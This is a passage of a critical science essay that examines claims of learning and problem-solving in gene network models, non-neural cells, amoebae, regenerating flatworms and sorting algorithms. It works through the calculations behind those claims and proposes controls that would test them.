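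Biswas and colleagues used differential equations to test 35 models from a public database. They found some kind of memory in all but four, and three of those four had fewer than four nodes. (They write in their discussion that every model had some memory, which contradicts their results.) Thirty models had effective-stimulus memory. For each kind of memory, they calculated the percentage of eligible combinations that qualified rather than relying on a count of networks.

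Percentages can mislead when a network is small. One model has three nodes, which represent the same signalling protein with zero, one or two phosphate groups attached. Two of its six combinations passed the preliminary checks. In one, the response kept rising after the stimulus ended, and in the other it returned to its original behaviour, so the network scored 50 per cent for memory.

Large networks have the opposite problem, because a search through so many combinations will probably find one that qualifies by accident. A ten-node network has 720 combinations, so if one in 200 qualified by accident, it would have three or four on average. A positive result therefore means little until one knows how often networks that never evolved also produce it.

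Biswas and colleagues built 500 random networks to compare with the biological ones. Each had ten nodes, the average for the biological networks, and a similar number and arrangement of connections. Most kinds of memory were more common in the biological networks, and adding or deleting connections damaged their memory less. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* infers that evolution favours networks that can learn.

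That inference is premature because the two groups differed in more than their history. The biological models used equations for particular chemical reactions, with starting values that biologists had approved. The random models all used one general formula for genes, with connection strengths drawn from a fixed range. That formula alone might make memory rarer. Published models are also a biased sample. Biologists often model a system because it does something interesting, such as switching between two states or keeping time, and the 35 models included cell cycles and daily clocks. Memory may therefore be more common in a database of such models than in the networks of living cells.

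A better comparison would keep each biological model's equations and shuffle only which node acts on which. Levin and Biswas came closer to this in their Boolean work by comparing each network with randomized versions of itself. They report that the biological networks differed from the randomized ones in how well having one kind of memory predicts having another. This is better evidence that the wiring matters, but it does not show that evolution selected the networks for learning.

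### Stronger signals, noise and habituation

A stimulus of 100 times the normal maximum is far beyond what most drugs could do, so it matters whether weaker stimuli also work. At 10 and 50 times the normal level, 52 per cent of the models kept the same number of memories, and 10 per cent lost some. Random noise in the simulation raised the amount of memory by 20 per cent on average, most notably associative memory. Biswas and colleagues take this as a sign that noise helps. But noise can also push a response over the threshold by chance, and an experimenter would have to repeat the same combination many times to tell the difference.

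Biswas and colleagues also looked for habituation by stimulating a node six times. The response had to fall by a factor of 1.5 from each stimulation to the next. Of the 35 models, 27 had at least one combination that met this standard, and 27 had at least one that showed the reverse, sensitization. In 17 of the 27 models with habituation, stimulating another node restored the response in at least one case. They hope doctors could use such a stimulus when a drug stops working.

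Biswas and colleagues' main example of habituation is flawed because the stimulated node never returned to its original level between stimulations, which made the later stimulations weaker than the first. If someone taps a dish of *Stentor* more softly each time, fewer cells contract, but that doesn't mean the cells have learned to ignore the taps. Researchers test *Stentor* with a stronger stimulus after habituation, but Biswas and colleagues did not. They did restore the response with a different stimulus, which is some evidence against simple exhaustion, but it would be more convincing if the original stimulus had stayed the same strength.

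### A measure of the whole network

Another approach is to look at how a network's organization changes during training. Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, found that causal emergence in network models was higher after conditioning than before. Causal emergence is roughly the information that the state of a whole system gives about its future, beyond what its parts give separately.

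For example, imagine two genes that turn on and off at random, except that the number of active genes always stays even if it starts even and odd if it starts odd. An observer must see both genes to predict whether the next number will be odd or even, because seeing only one gives no information about the next step.

By this measure, the trained networks had become more integrated. This result describes how training changes the whole network, whereas the pairing test measures only one response. It is weaker evidence of learning, however, because any lasting change that makes the parts depend more on each other might raise the measure. The increase after pairing therefore has to be compared with the increase after the same stimuli are presented at separate times. If the two increases are equal, the stimuli reorganized the network regardless of whether they were paired.

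### A latch that passes the pairing test

A latch is a device that a brief signal switches on and that stays on afterwards, such as a burglar alarm that rings until someone resets it. A network with one latch can pass the test for associative memory. It needs an effective stimulus E, a neutral stimulus N, a memory node M and a response R, each of which is 1 (on) or 0 (off). Two rules govern it:

- M turns on if E and N are both on, and then stays on.
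- R is on if E is on, or if N and M are both on.

Levin and Biswas use rules of this form to explain associative memory. M starts at 0, and the pairing test goes like this:

| Step | E | N | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral stimulus alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Effective stimulus alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral stimulus alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

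The neutral stimulus has no effect in the first row and produces the response in the last, so the network passes. It also passes the unpaired control. If the experimenter gives 20 effective stimuli and 20 neutral ones but never both at once, M stays at 0. The neutral stimulus alone then gives N = 1 and M = 0, so R stays off. Sensitization cannot explain the result either, since any number of effective stimuli alone leaves M at 0.

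After the pairing, an experimenter might test for extinction, as Pavlov did, by presenting the neutral stimulus alone a hundred times. In the toy network, nothing turns M off, so R comes on every time. The network can't learn gradually either, because the first pairing takes the response from 0 to 1 and nineteen more don't change it.

The objection to the network studies is that their test cannot tell a learning organism from certain door locks. A new key card does nothing on these locks until someone presents it together with a master card. From then on the new card opens the door, but few people would say that the lock has been conditioned.

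Biswas and colleagues partly accept the comparison. They write that an ordinary electrical latch works similarly to their simplest memories "but still can be thought of as a memory". That is fair for effective-stimulus memory, a test that a burglar alarm would pass. The alarm would fail the test for associative memory, which requires that two signals coincide to set the latch and that the latch then open a new route from the neutral stimulus to the response. A very simple arrangement containing a latch can pass this second test, though a latch alone cannot.

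### Protocols that separate latches from learners

One reply to the objection is to make the test harder. The random control described for dogs already separates the toy network from an animal. If 20 sounds and 20 meals are scattered at random over 100 minutes, the chance that at least one sound and one meal fall in the same minute is above 99 per cent. A single coincidence sets M, and the network then responds to the neutral stimulus permanently, even though the sound does not predict the food. Rescorla's animals did not become conditioned on such a schedule, because they were sensitive to whether the signal predicted the food.

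Extinction is a less reliable test, because a small change lets the same four nodes pass it. Suppose M also turns off whenever the neutral stimulus comes on without the effective one, and R depends on M's value at the start of the step. After a pairing, the neutral stimulus alone then produces the response only once, so the network shows extinction in a single trial. Pavlov's dogs partly recovered the response after a rest, but this network will not, because turning M off erases its only record of the pairing.

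A large enough group of latches can also produce gradual learning. If each pairing had a one in ten chance of setting the latch in any cell that was still off, then in a tissue of 1,000 cells about 100 would respond after the first pairing, 410 after the fifth and 651 after the tenth. The tissue would have a smooth learning curve even though each cell switches in a single step. Anyone who claims gradual learning therefore has to state whether the system is the cell or the tissue, which is the first item of the test specification.

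Latches can do more in combination. *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2013 modelling study, describes a gene network with many two-state elements and some randomness that stores several overlapping associations. Its capacity grows only with the square root of the number of elements, so four times as many elements would store twice as many associations. By the study's calculations, a single network with a few tens of elements could hardly store more than one or two associations, but a large population of such networks has a much higher capacity, proportional to the number of elements. Even a brain might be made of parts that are individually no more capable than latches. Whether a system learns should therefore be judged by the tests the whole system passes, and finding a latch inside it does not refute the claim that it learns.

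Biswas and colleagues also tried a richer protocol, training networks on two associations. When they trained one association and then the other, every biological and random network lost both, whereas dogs easily learn about a sound and later about a light. When they trained both associations at the same time, the biological networks did worse than the random ones. Two biological networks kept both associations in some combinations, compared with roughly half of the random networks.

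The Boolean work also distinguishes associations that last from ones that the network later loses. An association that fades with time might be mistaken for one that was extinguished. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could take two copies of the trained network, present the neutral stimulus repeatedly to one, and leave the other unstimulated for the same length of time. If only the first copy loses the association, the unrewarded presentations caused the loss. Biswas and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2022 for effective-stimulus memory and found that testing generally did not destroy it. Time alone caused more loss, with 12 of the 30 networks losing over half of these memories at long delays.

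The reply works only for networks that someone has tested with the harder protocols. For most of the published models, the evidence supports the narrow claim that activating two nodes together can give one of them a lasting influence on a third, but it does not yet support the comparison with a dog. The narrow claim is already useful to an engineer who wants to control the network, and it would make training a real option on Levin's axis of persuadability.

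### Training living cells

The models also leave out the rest of the cell. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that a network may behave differently in a living organism, and suggest laboratory tests as a next step. The patent application goes further, claiming a method of treatment in which a patient takes a powerful drug together with a harmless one until the harmless one has the same effect by itself. The evidence it describes comes from simulations.

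Experiments on living human cells have shown a simpler effect. In 2024 Kukushkin and colleagues took non-neural cells engineered to report the activity of a gene and gave them repeated chemical stimuli, either spaced out or all at once. According to *Consciousness emerges from temporal integration across biological scales*, the cells included kidney cells, and stimuli a few minutes apart activated genes associated with memory, while massed stimuli did not. *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes the result more cautiously, as better retention after spaced exposure. The cells responded through CREB, a protein that helps form memories in the brain. Lissek (2025) considers this kind of change in gene activity a promising candidate for how single cells learn.

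The experiment shows that non-neural cells respond to the timing of a stimulus as well as its amount. It does not show conditioning, because there was no neutral stimulus for the cells to associate with anything. A simpler mechanism than learning could also produce a spacing effect. For example, a camera flash that takes ten seconds to recharge will fire four times if someone presses the button briefly four times, ten seconds apart, but only once if they hold it down for as long as the four presses combined. A cell's signalling pathway might likewise need a few minutes to recover between doses.

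An experimenter could distinguish memory from recovery by giving all the cells an identical new dose a day later. The two groups should react differently to it if spaced training had changed how the cells respond to later events. If the pathway had merely recovered between the original doses, the groups should react alike once the effects of those doses had worn off.

Conditioning would need many more doses and controls, and automation would help with that. An experiment with paired, unpaired and random groups, twelve dishes per group, and 20 doses of each of two chemicals per dish would require 1,440 doses, all given at exact times and most followed by a rinse. Erickson and colleagues posted the preprint *A platform for automated training of mammalian cell physiology* in August 2026, and it appears in the Levin Lab's *Preprints*. Such a platform makes it practical to train mammalian cells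 on a fixed schedule, but having the equipment is not evidence that cells can associate two stimuli.

No one appears to have shown yet, with a random control, that an unmodified gene network in a living human cell can acquire a conditioned response. To show it, an experimenter would pair a chemical that activates a chosen gene with one that does not, rinse both away and later give the second alone. The rinse matters because traces of the first chemical could activate the gene, much as leftover bacteria may have attracted Gelber's *Paramecium*. The unpaired and random groups would receive the same chemicals and rinses. If the gene became just as active in those groups, the claim of conditioning would fail.

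## Measuring search efficiency in amoebae and regenerating flatworms

A test for conditioning cannot compare a gene network that links two signals with a worm that rebuilds its head, because they perform different tasks. Chis-Ciure and Levin propose a common scale. They treat any system with a goal as searching for it, and score the system by how much more efficiently it searches than a blind search would. This score, K, is meant to quantify William James's idea of reaching a fixed goal by variable means. They report that even simple organisms search from two hundred to a sextillion (10²¹) times more efficiently than a blind search.

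### The five parts of a problem space

The idea of a problem space comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, who in 1972 described human problem-solving as a search through possible states. Chis-Ciure and Levin write a problem space as P = ⟨S, O, C, E, H⟩. A simple example is a walker on a line of 100 steps.

| Part | Meaning | Walker on a line |
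|---|---|---|
| S, states | The configurations the system can be in, including the start and the goal | Positions 0 to 100, starting at 0, with the goal at 100 |
| O, operators | The moves between states, each with a cost | One step left or right, at a cost of 1 |
| C, constraints | The moves that are physically impossible | No step to the left of 0 |
| E, evaluation | How good or bad each state is for the system | The distance left to 100 |
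| H, horizon | How many moves ahead the system can take into account | One |

The score is then

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

where τ_blind is the average cost for a random walker to reach the goal, and τ_agent is the average cost for the system under test. A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and each further point means a tenfold saving.

To find how many moves a blind search takes on the line, let T(x) be the average number of moves a random walker needs to reach the goal from position x. The goal is at 100, so T(100) = 0. From any position between 0 and 100, the walker steps left or right with equal chance, so T(x) = 1 + ½T(x − 1) + ½T(x + 1). At 0 it can only step right, so T(0) = 1 + T(1). The formula T(x) = 10,000 − x² meets these conditions, so a random walker starting at 0 needs 10,000 moves on average. A walker that always steps right needs 100, so its K is log₁₀(10,000/100)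 = 2.

On a line of 1,000 steps, the random walker needs a million moves and the direct walker 1,000, so K rises to 3, even though the direct walker follows the same rule as before and is no cleverer. Longer tasks give higher scores because the random walker's number of moves grows with the square of the distance, while the direct walker's grows only in proportion to the distance. This example conflicts with Chis-Ciure and Levin's claim that K automatically corrects for the difficulty of the task because both numbers grow with the size of the space.

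They also want to add up K across the stages of a search, to show where in an organism the search becomes more efficient. This works only if the stages' ratios of random to direct moves multiply, a condition they state. When one stage follows another, however, the moves normally add. Walking two separate lines of 100 steps, one after the other, takes the random walker 20,000 moves and the direct walker 200. K for the whole journey is still 2, although the K values of the two stages add up to 4.

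### An amoeba following a chemical

When the soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* starves, it crawls towards higher concentrations of cyclic AMP, a chemical that other starving cells release. This is chemotaxis, or movement along a chemical gradient.

In the model by Chis-Ciure and Levin, the states are the positions of about 500 patches on the cell's surface. A move is the growth of a pseudopod, a temporary bulge about 3 micrometres long. The cell grows one roughly every 15 seconds. The constraints are the tension and limited area of the membrane, which rule out bulges that would tear the cell. The evaluation is the energy the cell uses per unit of distance. Cyclic AMP takes about a third of a second to diffuse across the cell, close to the model's time step of 0.3 seconds, so Chis-Ciure and Levin set the horizon at one step.

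The calculation of K uses almost none of this. The cell has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. The null model is a cell that wanders without direction. Chis-Ciure and Levin use a rate of spread of 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute for this cell, based on tracking experiments. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They assume that a cell following the gradient needs about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times faster and K is 2.18 to 2.30.

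A strength of this null model is that it rests on measurements of real cells. Chis-Ciure and Levin also try another common formula for the wandering time, which halves that time and lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00. The figure of 100 seconds is more doubtful, because it conflicts with their own description of the moves. A cell that advances 3 micrometres every 15 seconds needs 33 pseudopods, or about 500 seconds, to go 100 micrometres in a straight line. With that figure, K is only about 1.5 to 1.6, which means the amoeba still beats chance, but by thirty or forty times instead of two hundred.

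An experimenter could avoid the mismatch by timing the same cells in the same chamber with and without a gradient. *A Stochastic Description of Dictyostelium Chemotaxis* describes a suitable chamber, in which starved cells crawled through stable gradients of cyclic AMP and, in one experiment, without a gradient.

The size of the chamber would matter, though. On the line of 100 steps, the random walker starts at a wall. Moving the wall 900 steps further back lets the walker stray a long way in the wrong direction, which raises its average from 10,000 moves to 190,000. K for the direct walker rises from 2 to 3.3, although its path is the same. Without a wall, the random walker's average and K are both infinite. For the same reason, an amoeba would score higher in a wide dish than in a narrow one, even if it crawled the same path at the same speed.

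### Flatworms that regrow a head in barium

The much larger score comes from *Dugesia japonica*, a planarian flatworm that can regrow its whole body from a fragment. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019) studied how these worms come to tolerate barium chloride. Barium blocks potassium channels, the pores that let potassium ions cross a cell's membrane. Cells maintain a voltage across the membrane partly by controlling this flow. According to the data description at DDBJ, a Japanese genetic archive, the voltage in the worm's head collapses and the head's cells then destroy themselves.

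Chis-Ciure and Levin report that about 83 per cent of worms in a 1 millimolar barium solution lost the front of the body within 72 hours. A bud of new tissue appeared after about 15 days, while the worms were still in barium. By day 37 they had heads of normal shape that barium did not harm. They lost this tolerance after 30 days in fresh water, and a second exposure destroyed their heads within 24 hours, so the tolerance did not come from a permanent genetic change.

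The 2019 team also measured which genes were active in the new heads. About 2,700 gene transcripts, 1.98 per cent of the total, differed from normal. One of them, newly active, encodes an ion channel called TRPMα. Drugs that inhibit this type of channel removed the tolerance, so some of the changes helped the worm.

In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, Levin argues that evolution is unlikely to have prepared planarians for barium, so their cells must find which genes to change among a vast number of possibilities. Barium may well be new to planarians, but the collapse in voltage it causes inside their cells may not be. A sprinkler system installed in 1980 will respond to a burning lithium battery because it reacts to heat, whatever the source. If planarian cells have a general response to a collapse in voltage, they could adapt to barium with very little searching.

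### How the flatworm reaches a score of 21

Chis-Ciure and Levin describe the worm's states by the density of stem cells and other cell types in each region, and by the pattern of voltage from head to tail. The moves are cell division, migration and specialization. The constraints are the signals that distinguish the head end from the tail end, and the mechanical limits on the tissue's shape. The evaluation compares the worm's ratio of length to width with the average for uninjured worms.

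The paper bases the flatworm's horizon on a phase of about six hours in its stem cells' division cycle. At one step per second, that is about 22,000 steps, compared with one for the amoeba. The paper calls the difference a growth in "predictive depth", but it shows only that one process takes longer than the other. By the same reasoning, a kettle that takes four minutes to boil would have a horizon of 240 steps.

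For the score they switch to a different space, made up of combinations of genes, and calculate the blind cost as follows:

1. Assume that tolerance requires changing ten particular genes out of the 2,700.
2. Count the possible sets of ten, which come to about 5.6 × 10²⁷.
3. Let each of the worm's 100,000 or so stem cells try one new set per division cycle of 30 hours.
4. Divide the sets among the cells. Trying them all takes 5.6 × 10²² cycles, or about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds.

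The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds. The ratio is about 2 × 10²¹, so K is about 21. Chis-Ciure and Levin call the null model very conservative because they started from 2,700 transcripts rather than all 138,026.

### How the null model sets the score

Chis-Ciure and Levin concede that K is "only as good as the null model", and the flatworm's score depends heavily on that model. Nothing in the experiment indicates that ten is the right number of genes, and putting other numbers into their formula gives the same worm very different scores.

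| Genes that have to change | Genes to choose from | K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,700 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 2,700 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2,700 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2,700 | 21.3 |
| 20 | 2,700 | 43.7 |
| 10 | 138,026 | 38.4 |
| 10 | 132 | 8.0 |

If one gene were enough, 100,000 cells would try every possibility in their first 30 hours, and blind search would beat the worm. If two were needed, the worm would do about as well as chance. So the claim that 21 is a lower bound is wrong unless someone shows that at least ten genes must change together.

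The last row uses a newer count from Levin's laboratory. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, repeated the barium experiment and sequenced worms individually. They compared 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium with six intact worms in plain water and six that had regrown from tail pieces in plain water. The 2019 study lacked this last group, which controls for genes whose expression changes whenever a worm regrows a head. Only 132 genes differed in expression between the barium worms and the intact ones, and 42 of those also differed in the worms regrown from tails.

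The counts of 132 and 2,700 are not strictly comparable. Kapsetaki and colleagues sequenced whole worms, which may dilute changes confined to the head, and they counted genes rather than transcripts. But swapping one published count for the other lowers K by 13 points, a factor of ten trillion, even though the worms' behavior is unchanged.

The calculation has deeper problems than the choice of numbers. Chis-Ciure and Levin require the random walker to work in the same problem space as the organism, with the same possible moves, but their walker can change any ten genes independently. A real cell cannot, because genes regulate one another and changing one often changes many. A walker limited to changes that cells can make would have far fewer combinations to try. The calculation also assumes that exactly one combination works. If one in a million did, K would fall by about six.

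The random searcher also gets no feedback until all ten genes are right. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, and a thief who has to guess all ten digits at once would need about five billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, he needs only about 45 turns. His K is then about 8, but that is because of the flaw in the lock. If cells recover a little with each helpful change, they too could get the genes right one at a time, and much of their score would come from the structure of the problem.

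K also leaves out failures. The formula requires an average cost, but the 37 days apply only to worms that grew a new head. Kapsetaki and colleagues report that some of their worms died in barium and so never reached the goal. Anyone using K would have to say in advance how to count deaths, for example by giving each one a fixed cost.

The score is more reliable for comparing two systems in the same problem space. The blind-search baseline is the same for both and cancels out, so their scores differ by the logarithm of the ratio between the resources each used. An experimenter could use this to test whether flatworms learn from barium. After the worms had lost their tolerance in fresh water, she would expose them again and time the regrowth. If it took 20 days instead of 37, K would rise by log₁₀(37/20), or 0.27, whatever null model she chose. She would need a control group that had lost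 and regrown their heads once without barium, since practice alone might speed up regrowth.

### Whether the cells search at all

A high K shows that a system reached its goal faster than a random searcher would, but it doesn't show that the system searched. Someone who already knows a lock's combination, for example, opens it at once and gets the highest score. The worms' performance could likewise be explained by a built-in response to disturbed voltage.

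The sequencing results do not show whether the worms have a built-in response or search for a solution. Ten of the 12 barium worms had similar patterns of gene activity, and the other two may have formed a second group, though Kapsetaki and colleagues warn that two worms are too few to be sure. They interpret this as evidence for one or two solutions rather than a different one in each animal. That fits a built-in response well, but it also fits a search that keeps reaching the same solutions because few exist. Sequencing kills the worm, so nobody can follow one animal's gene activity from start to finish.

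Sampling different worms on successive days would help show whether the cells search for a response or have one built in. If they try many combinations, worms sampled on day 5 should differ from one another more than worms sampled on day 37. If the response is built in, the same genes should change in roughly the same order in every worm from the first days. That result would refute the claim that the cells search, however large K was.

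### A drifting bead and the clause about obstacles

If K measures intelligence, objects that merely drift should not score well. A plastic bead one micrometre across diffuses in water at about 26 square micrometres a minute, a little more slowly than the amoeba wanders. A current of one micrometre a second carries the bead 100 micrometres in 100 seconds. By the formula used for the amoeba, a random search would take the bead about 23,000 seconds, so its K is 2.4, slightly higher than the amoeba's.

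Chis-Ciure and Levin address this by requiring the random walker to face the same conditions as the system. If the current belongs to the surroundings, the random walker drifts in it too, and K falls to 0. This is the right result, but it depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For the amoeba, which unlike the bead has its own machinery for following a gradient, an experimenter can draw the boundary by disabling the receptors that detect cyclic AMP. The gradient is still there, but the cell can no longer follow it, so the difference in travel time between intact and disabled cells is due to that machinery.

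Another possible defence is that their definition requires a system to reach its goal "despite unforeseen obstacles". They treat an obstacle as an extra forbidden move that becomes known only once it is within the system's horizon. A cup-shaped barrier with its open side facing the current would trap the bead, so the clause excludes it. But the formula for K has no term for obstacles, and the amoeba's score comes from a trial without any. For this defence to work, the test would have to include obstacles, with one score for the clear path and another for the blocked one.

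Even then, some non-living things would qualify. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* discusses self-propelled oil droplets that can follow chemical gradients and avoid obstacles. The article does not count this as cognition, which it defines as a link between sensing and movement that serves the system's own needs. By that definition, a feather in the wind does not even behave, since it does nothing to stay aloft and gains nothing by staying there. K does not require that movement serve the system's needs. An attractive chemical also spreads round the end of a wall, so anything that follows its gradient may get past the wall without any skill at detours.

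The flatworm comes closer than the amoeba to meeting James's criterion of a fixed goal reached by variable means. Barium stops the worm's cells from controlling their voltage in the usual way, but the worm still ends up with a normally shaped head, built from cells with a different set of active ion channels. This judgment doesn't require calculating K, the measure of search efficiency.

### Adams's objection and the two-headed worms

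The philosopher Fred Adams would not accept any value of K as evidence of cognition. Chis-Ciure and Levin report his 2018 argument that biologists who credit cells and plants with learning or decisions have loosened the meaning of those words. He thinks real cognition needs internal representations, which are states that stand for something else. These states must be able to represent a thing under one description and not another, as when a woman wants to meet the new head teacher but not her noisy neighbour, because she doesn't know they are the same person. They must also be able to be wrong. An amoeba might climb a gradient without any state that meets these conditions.

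Chis-Ciure and Levin reply with another experiment on planarians. The middle piece of a normal worm regrows one head and one tail. Researchers can alter the pattern of voltage along the body with a drug that lets ions through cell membranes. The treated worm still has one head, and the genes typical of heads are active only at that end. But when someone cuts the worm in plain water, its middle piece grows a head at each end.

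Blocking the channels that connect neighbouring cells has a similar effect. The Scientist reports that temporarily blocking them with a drug made a quarter of the worms regrow with two heads. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that such worms regrow two heads when cut again in water, long after the drug has left their tissues. In Tufts Now's *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms’ regenerative body plan after injury* (2017), Levin says that electrical signals instruct the body how to rebuild itself.

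These results are good evidence that the tissue stores information about its future shape separately from its present shape. Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a representation of a state of affairs that does not yet exist. The results fit the part of Levin's proposal about stored goals, since an experimenter can change the goal and leave the cells to build the new shape.

But the stored pattern works more like a thermostat's dial than like a belief. Turning the dial to 17 in a room at 20 degrees sets a target, and the heater stays off until the room cools to match it. Likewise, a pattern for two heads in a worm with one head is a target that the body grows to match after a cut, rather than a false report about the worm's current shape. Chis-Ciure and Levin add that growing tissue can misread its stored pattern and produce abnormal bodies. Such cases come closer to error, but a jammed photocopier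 also produces abnormal results without representing anything falsely. To show that tissue can represent something falsely, an experimenter might give it a false signal that its tail was missing, then see whether it stopped building a second tail once other signals indicated that the first was still there.

The worms show no evidence of representing one thing under different descriptions. The two stable outcomes, one head or two, are also compatible with a latch like the one in the toy gene network, though the real pattern extends over a whole body.

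Facchin argues in *Why can't we say what cognition is* that cognitive science cannot currently identify a set of conditions that all and only cases of cognition meet. If so, Adams cannot treat his own conditions as settled. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K does not by definition amount to cognition in Adams's sense, but they end by asking what else cognition could be. A sceptic can answer that K measures how well a system's behaviour suits a particular problem, and that a direct walker, a bead in a current and a thief with a noisy lock can all score well.

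Planarians may offer a better candidate for a representation that can be wrong. *Bioelectric networks* describes worms that learned to expect food on a rough patch of the dish and still showed signs of that expectation after losing their heads and growing new ones. An experimenter can make the expectation false by moving the food. But the worms act on it only once they have a new brain, so the result is evidence about where a memory can survive. It does not show whether tissue without a brain can be mistaken about anything.

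## Sorting algorithms tested for problem-solving

Nobody knows every step by which a flatworm's cells regrow a head, so an undiscovered mechanism could always explain their success. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) therefore looked for problem-solving in sorting algorithms, short programs that put numbers in order and whose steps are fully known. They treated sorting as a simple model of how a body arranges its organs in the right order from head to tail. They used James's definition of intelligence, and by "goal" they meant only a target state that a system can reach under a range of challenges.

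### Bubble sort with and without a controller

Ordinary bubble sort goes along a list from left to right, compares each number with the next, and swaps them if the larger comes first. Starting from 4 2 5 1 3, it works like this:

1. The first pass swaps 4 with 2, then 5 with 1, then 5 with 3, which gives 2 4 1 3 5.
2. The second pass swaps 4 with 1, then 4 with 3, which gives 2 1 3 4 5.
3. The third pass swaps 2 with 1, which gives 1 2 3 4 5.
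4. The fourth pass finds nothing to swap, and the program stops.

In the altered version, each number, which the paper calls a cell, applies the rule itself, without a central program going through the list. A cell moves left if it is smaller than its left neighbour and right if it is larger than its right neighbour, and all the cells run at once.

Zhang and colleagues altered two other algorithms in the same way. In their insertion sort, a cell swaps with a larger left neighbour, but only once everything to its left is in order. In their selection sort, each cell has a target position, initially the far left. If the cell there holds a larger number, the two cells swap places, however far apart they are. If it holds a smaller number, the target moves one place to the right.

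All three altered versions sorted lists of 100 numbers. Bubble sort took 2,449 swaps on average, insertion sort 2,483 and selection sort 1,095. Bubble sort and insertion sort should each need about 2,475 swaps, because a list of 100 contains 4,950 pairs of numbers, about half of which start in the wrong order, and swapping two neighbours corrects exactly one pair.

### Lists with frozen cells

The experimenters then damaged some cells by freezing them. A movable frozen cell never starts a swap, but other cells can move it. An immovable one stays where it is. The experimenters measured failure by counting the cells that ended up smaller than their left neighbour. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

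| Frozen cells | Bubble, movable | Selection, movable | Bubble, immovable | Selection, immovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

When Zhang and colleagues ran the ordinary versions with the same kinds of damage, those versions made more errors than the altered ones. Sorting without a controller is therefore more robust, at least for these three algorithms.

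The rules explain the errors with immovable cells very well. A bubble cell can only swap with a neighbour, so it never gets past an immovable one. The cells on each side therefore sort separately, which leaves the left side's largest number and the right side's smallest next to the immovable cell. The first is usually larger than the immovable cell's number and the second usually smaller, so each immovable cell should cause slightly fewer than two errors. With one, two and three immovable cells at random places in a list of 100, the exact averages are 1.90, 3.67 and 5.35 errors, very close to the simulated results. Selection cells can jump over an immovable cell, so the other cells end up in order and the immovable one is usually out of order with just one neighbour.

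By James's standard, the bubble cells do badly against an immovable obstacle, because they stop on either side of it instead of finding a way around.

### Losing order before gaining it

The paper's most striking claim is that these lists show "delayed gratification", which means moving away from a goal in order to get closer to it later. Zhang and colleagues measure progress by "sortedness", the share of cells that are larger than their left neighbour, with the first cell always counted as correct. When sortedness falls and then rises, the score for delayed gratification is

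D = (gain − loss) / loss

A score of 0 means the list only recovers what it lost, and a score of 1 means it gains twice as much as it lost.

The paper's example is a cell of value 3 that cannot enter third place and takes fourth place instead. The list below behaves the same way under the selection rule. The 4, in bold, is frozen and immovable.

| Step | List | Cells in order | Pairs in the wrong order |
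|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 2 **4** 5 7 6 3 | 5 of 7 | 5 |
| The 3 swaps into fourth place | 1 2 **4** 3 7 6 5 | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| The 5 swaps into fifth place | 1 2 **4** 3 5 6 7 | 6 of 7 | 1 |

Sortedness falls by one cell and then rises by two, so D is 1. The frozen cell causes the fall. If the 4 could move, the 3 would take third place, the 4 fourth and the 5 fifth, and sortedness would never fall.

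However, in the selection rule that Zhang and colleagues state, a cell's target moves to the next position only when a smaller number occupies the current one. The 4 is larger than the 3, so under that rule the 3 would keep attempting to swap into third place forever. The detour seems to require another step that moves the target when a swap fails. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that the algorithms contain no explicit steps for handling a cell that does not follow instructions.

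Zhang and colleagues point out that a random walker also sometimes moves away from its goal, so they checked whether the scores depended on obstacles. Bubble sort's average score rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. Insertion sort's rose from 1.1 to 1.19. Selection sort, the only one of the three in which a cell can take a detour like the one in the table, showed no clear trend. The ordinary versions of bubble and insertion sort also scored higher with more frozen cells, so the effect does not require cells that act for themselves.

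They conclude that bubble and insertion sort backtrack more when they meet defective cells. But D compares the size of a gain with the loss before it, so a higher score need not mean more backtracking. If the frozen cells are immovable, the higher score may also have a simpler explanation, because three of them divide a bubble-sorted list into at most four shorter lists that sort independently. A good control would run lists of those lengths side by side with nothing frozen. If the score rose just as much, the increase would reflect the length of the lists and not a response to obstacles.

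The choice of measure is a more serious problem. Sortedness depends only on neighbouring cells, and it falls even in the ordinary bubble sort of 4 2 5 1 3, where nothing is frozen. Four of the five cells are in order after the first swap, but only three after the second. Under each of the three rules, every swap puts a smaller number to the left of a larger one, which always reduces the number of pairs, adjacent or not, that are in the wrong order. That count, in the last column of the table, falls from 5 to 4 to 1 during the supposed detour.

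By this second measure, the lists never move away from their goal, with or without frozen cells, just like the marble in the bowl. Zhang and colleagues could answer that neighbours are what matter in a body, where an eye has to be next to the right tissue. That is a reason to measure sortedness, but it doesn't show that a temporary fall in sortedness is a strategy.

### Clusters of cells that follow the same rule

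Because each cell follows its own rule, Zhang and colleagues could mix rules in one list. They assigned the rules to cells at random, and the mixed lists still sorted completely. They also measured "aggregation", the share of cells whose left neighbour follows the same rule. With two rules in equal numbers, aggregation should be about 0.5 at the start, and it should return to 0.5 at the end because each cell's final place depends only on its number. In between, it rose, although no cell can detect which rule another follows.

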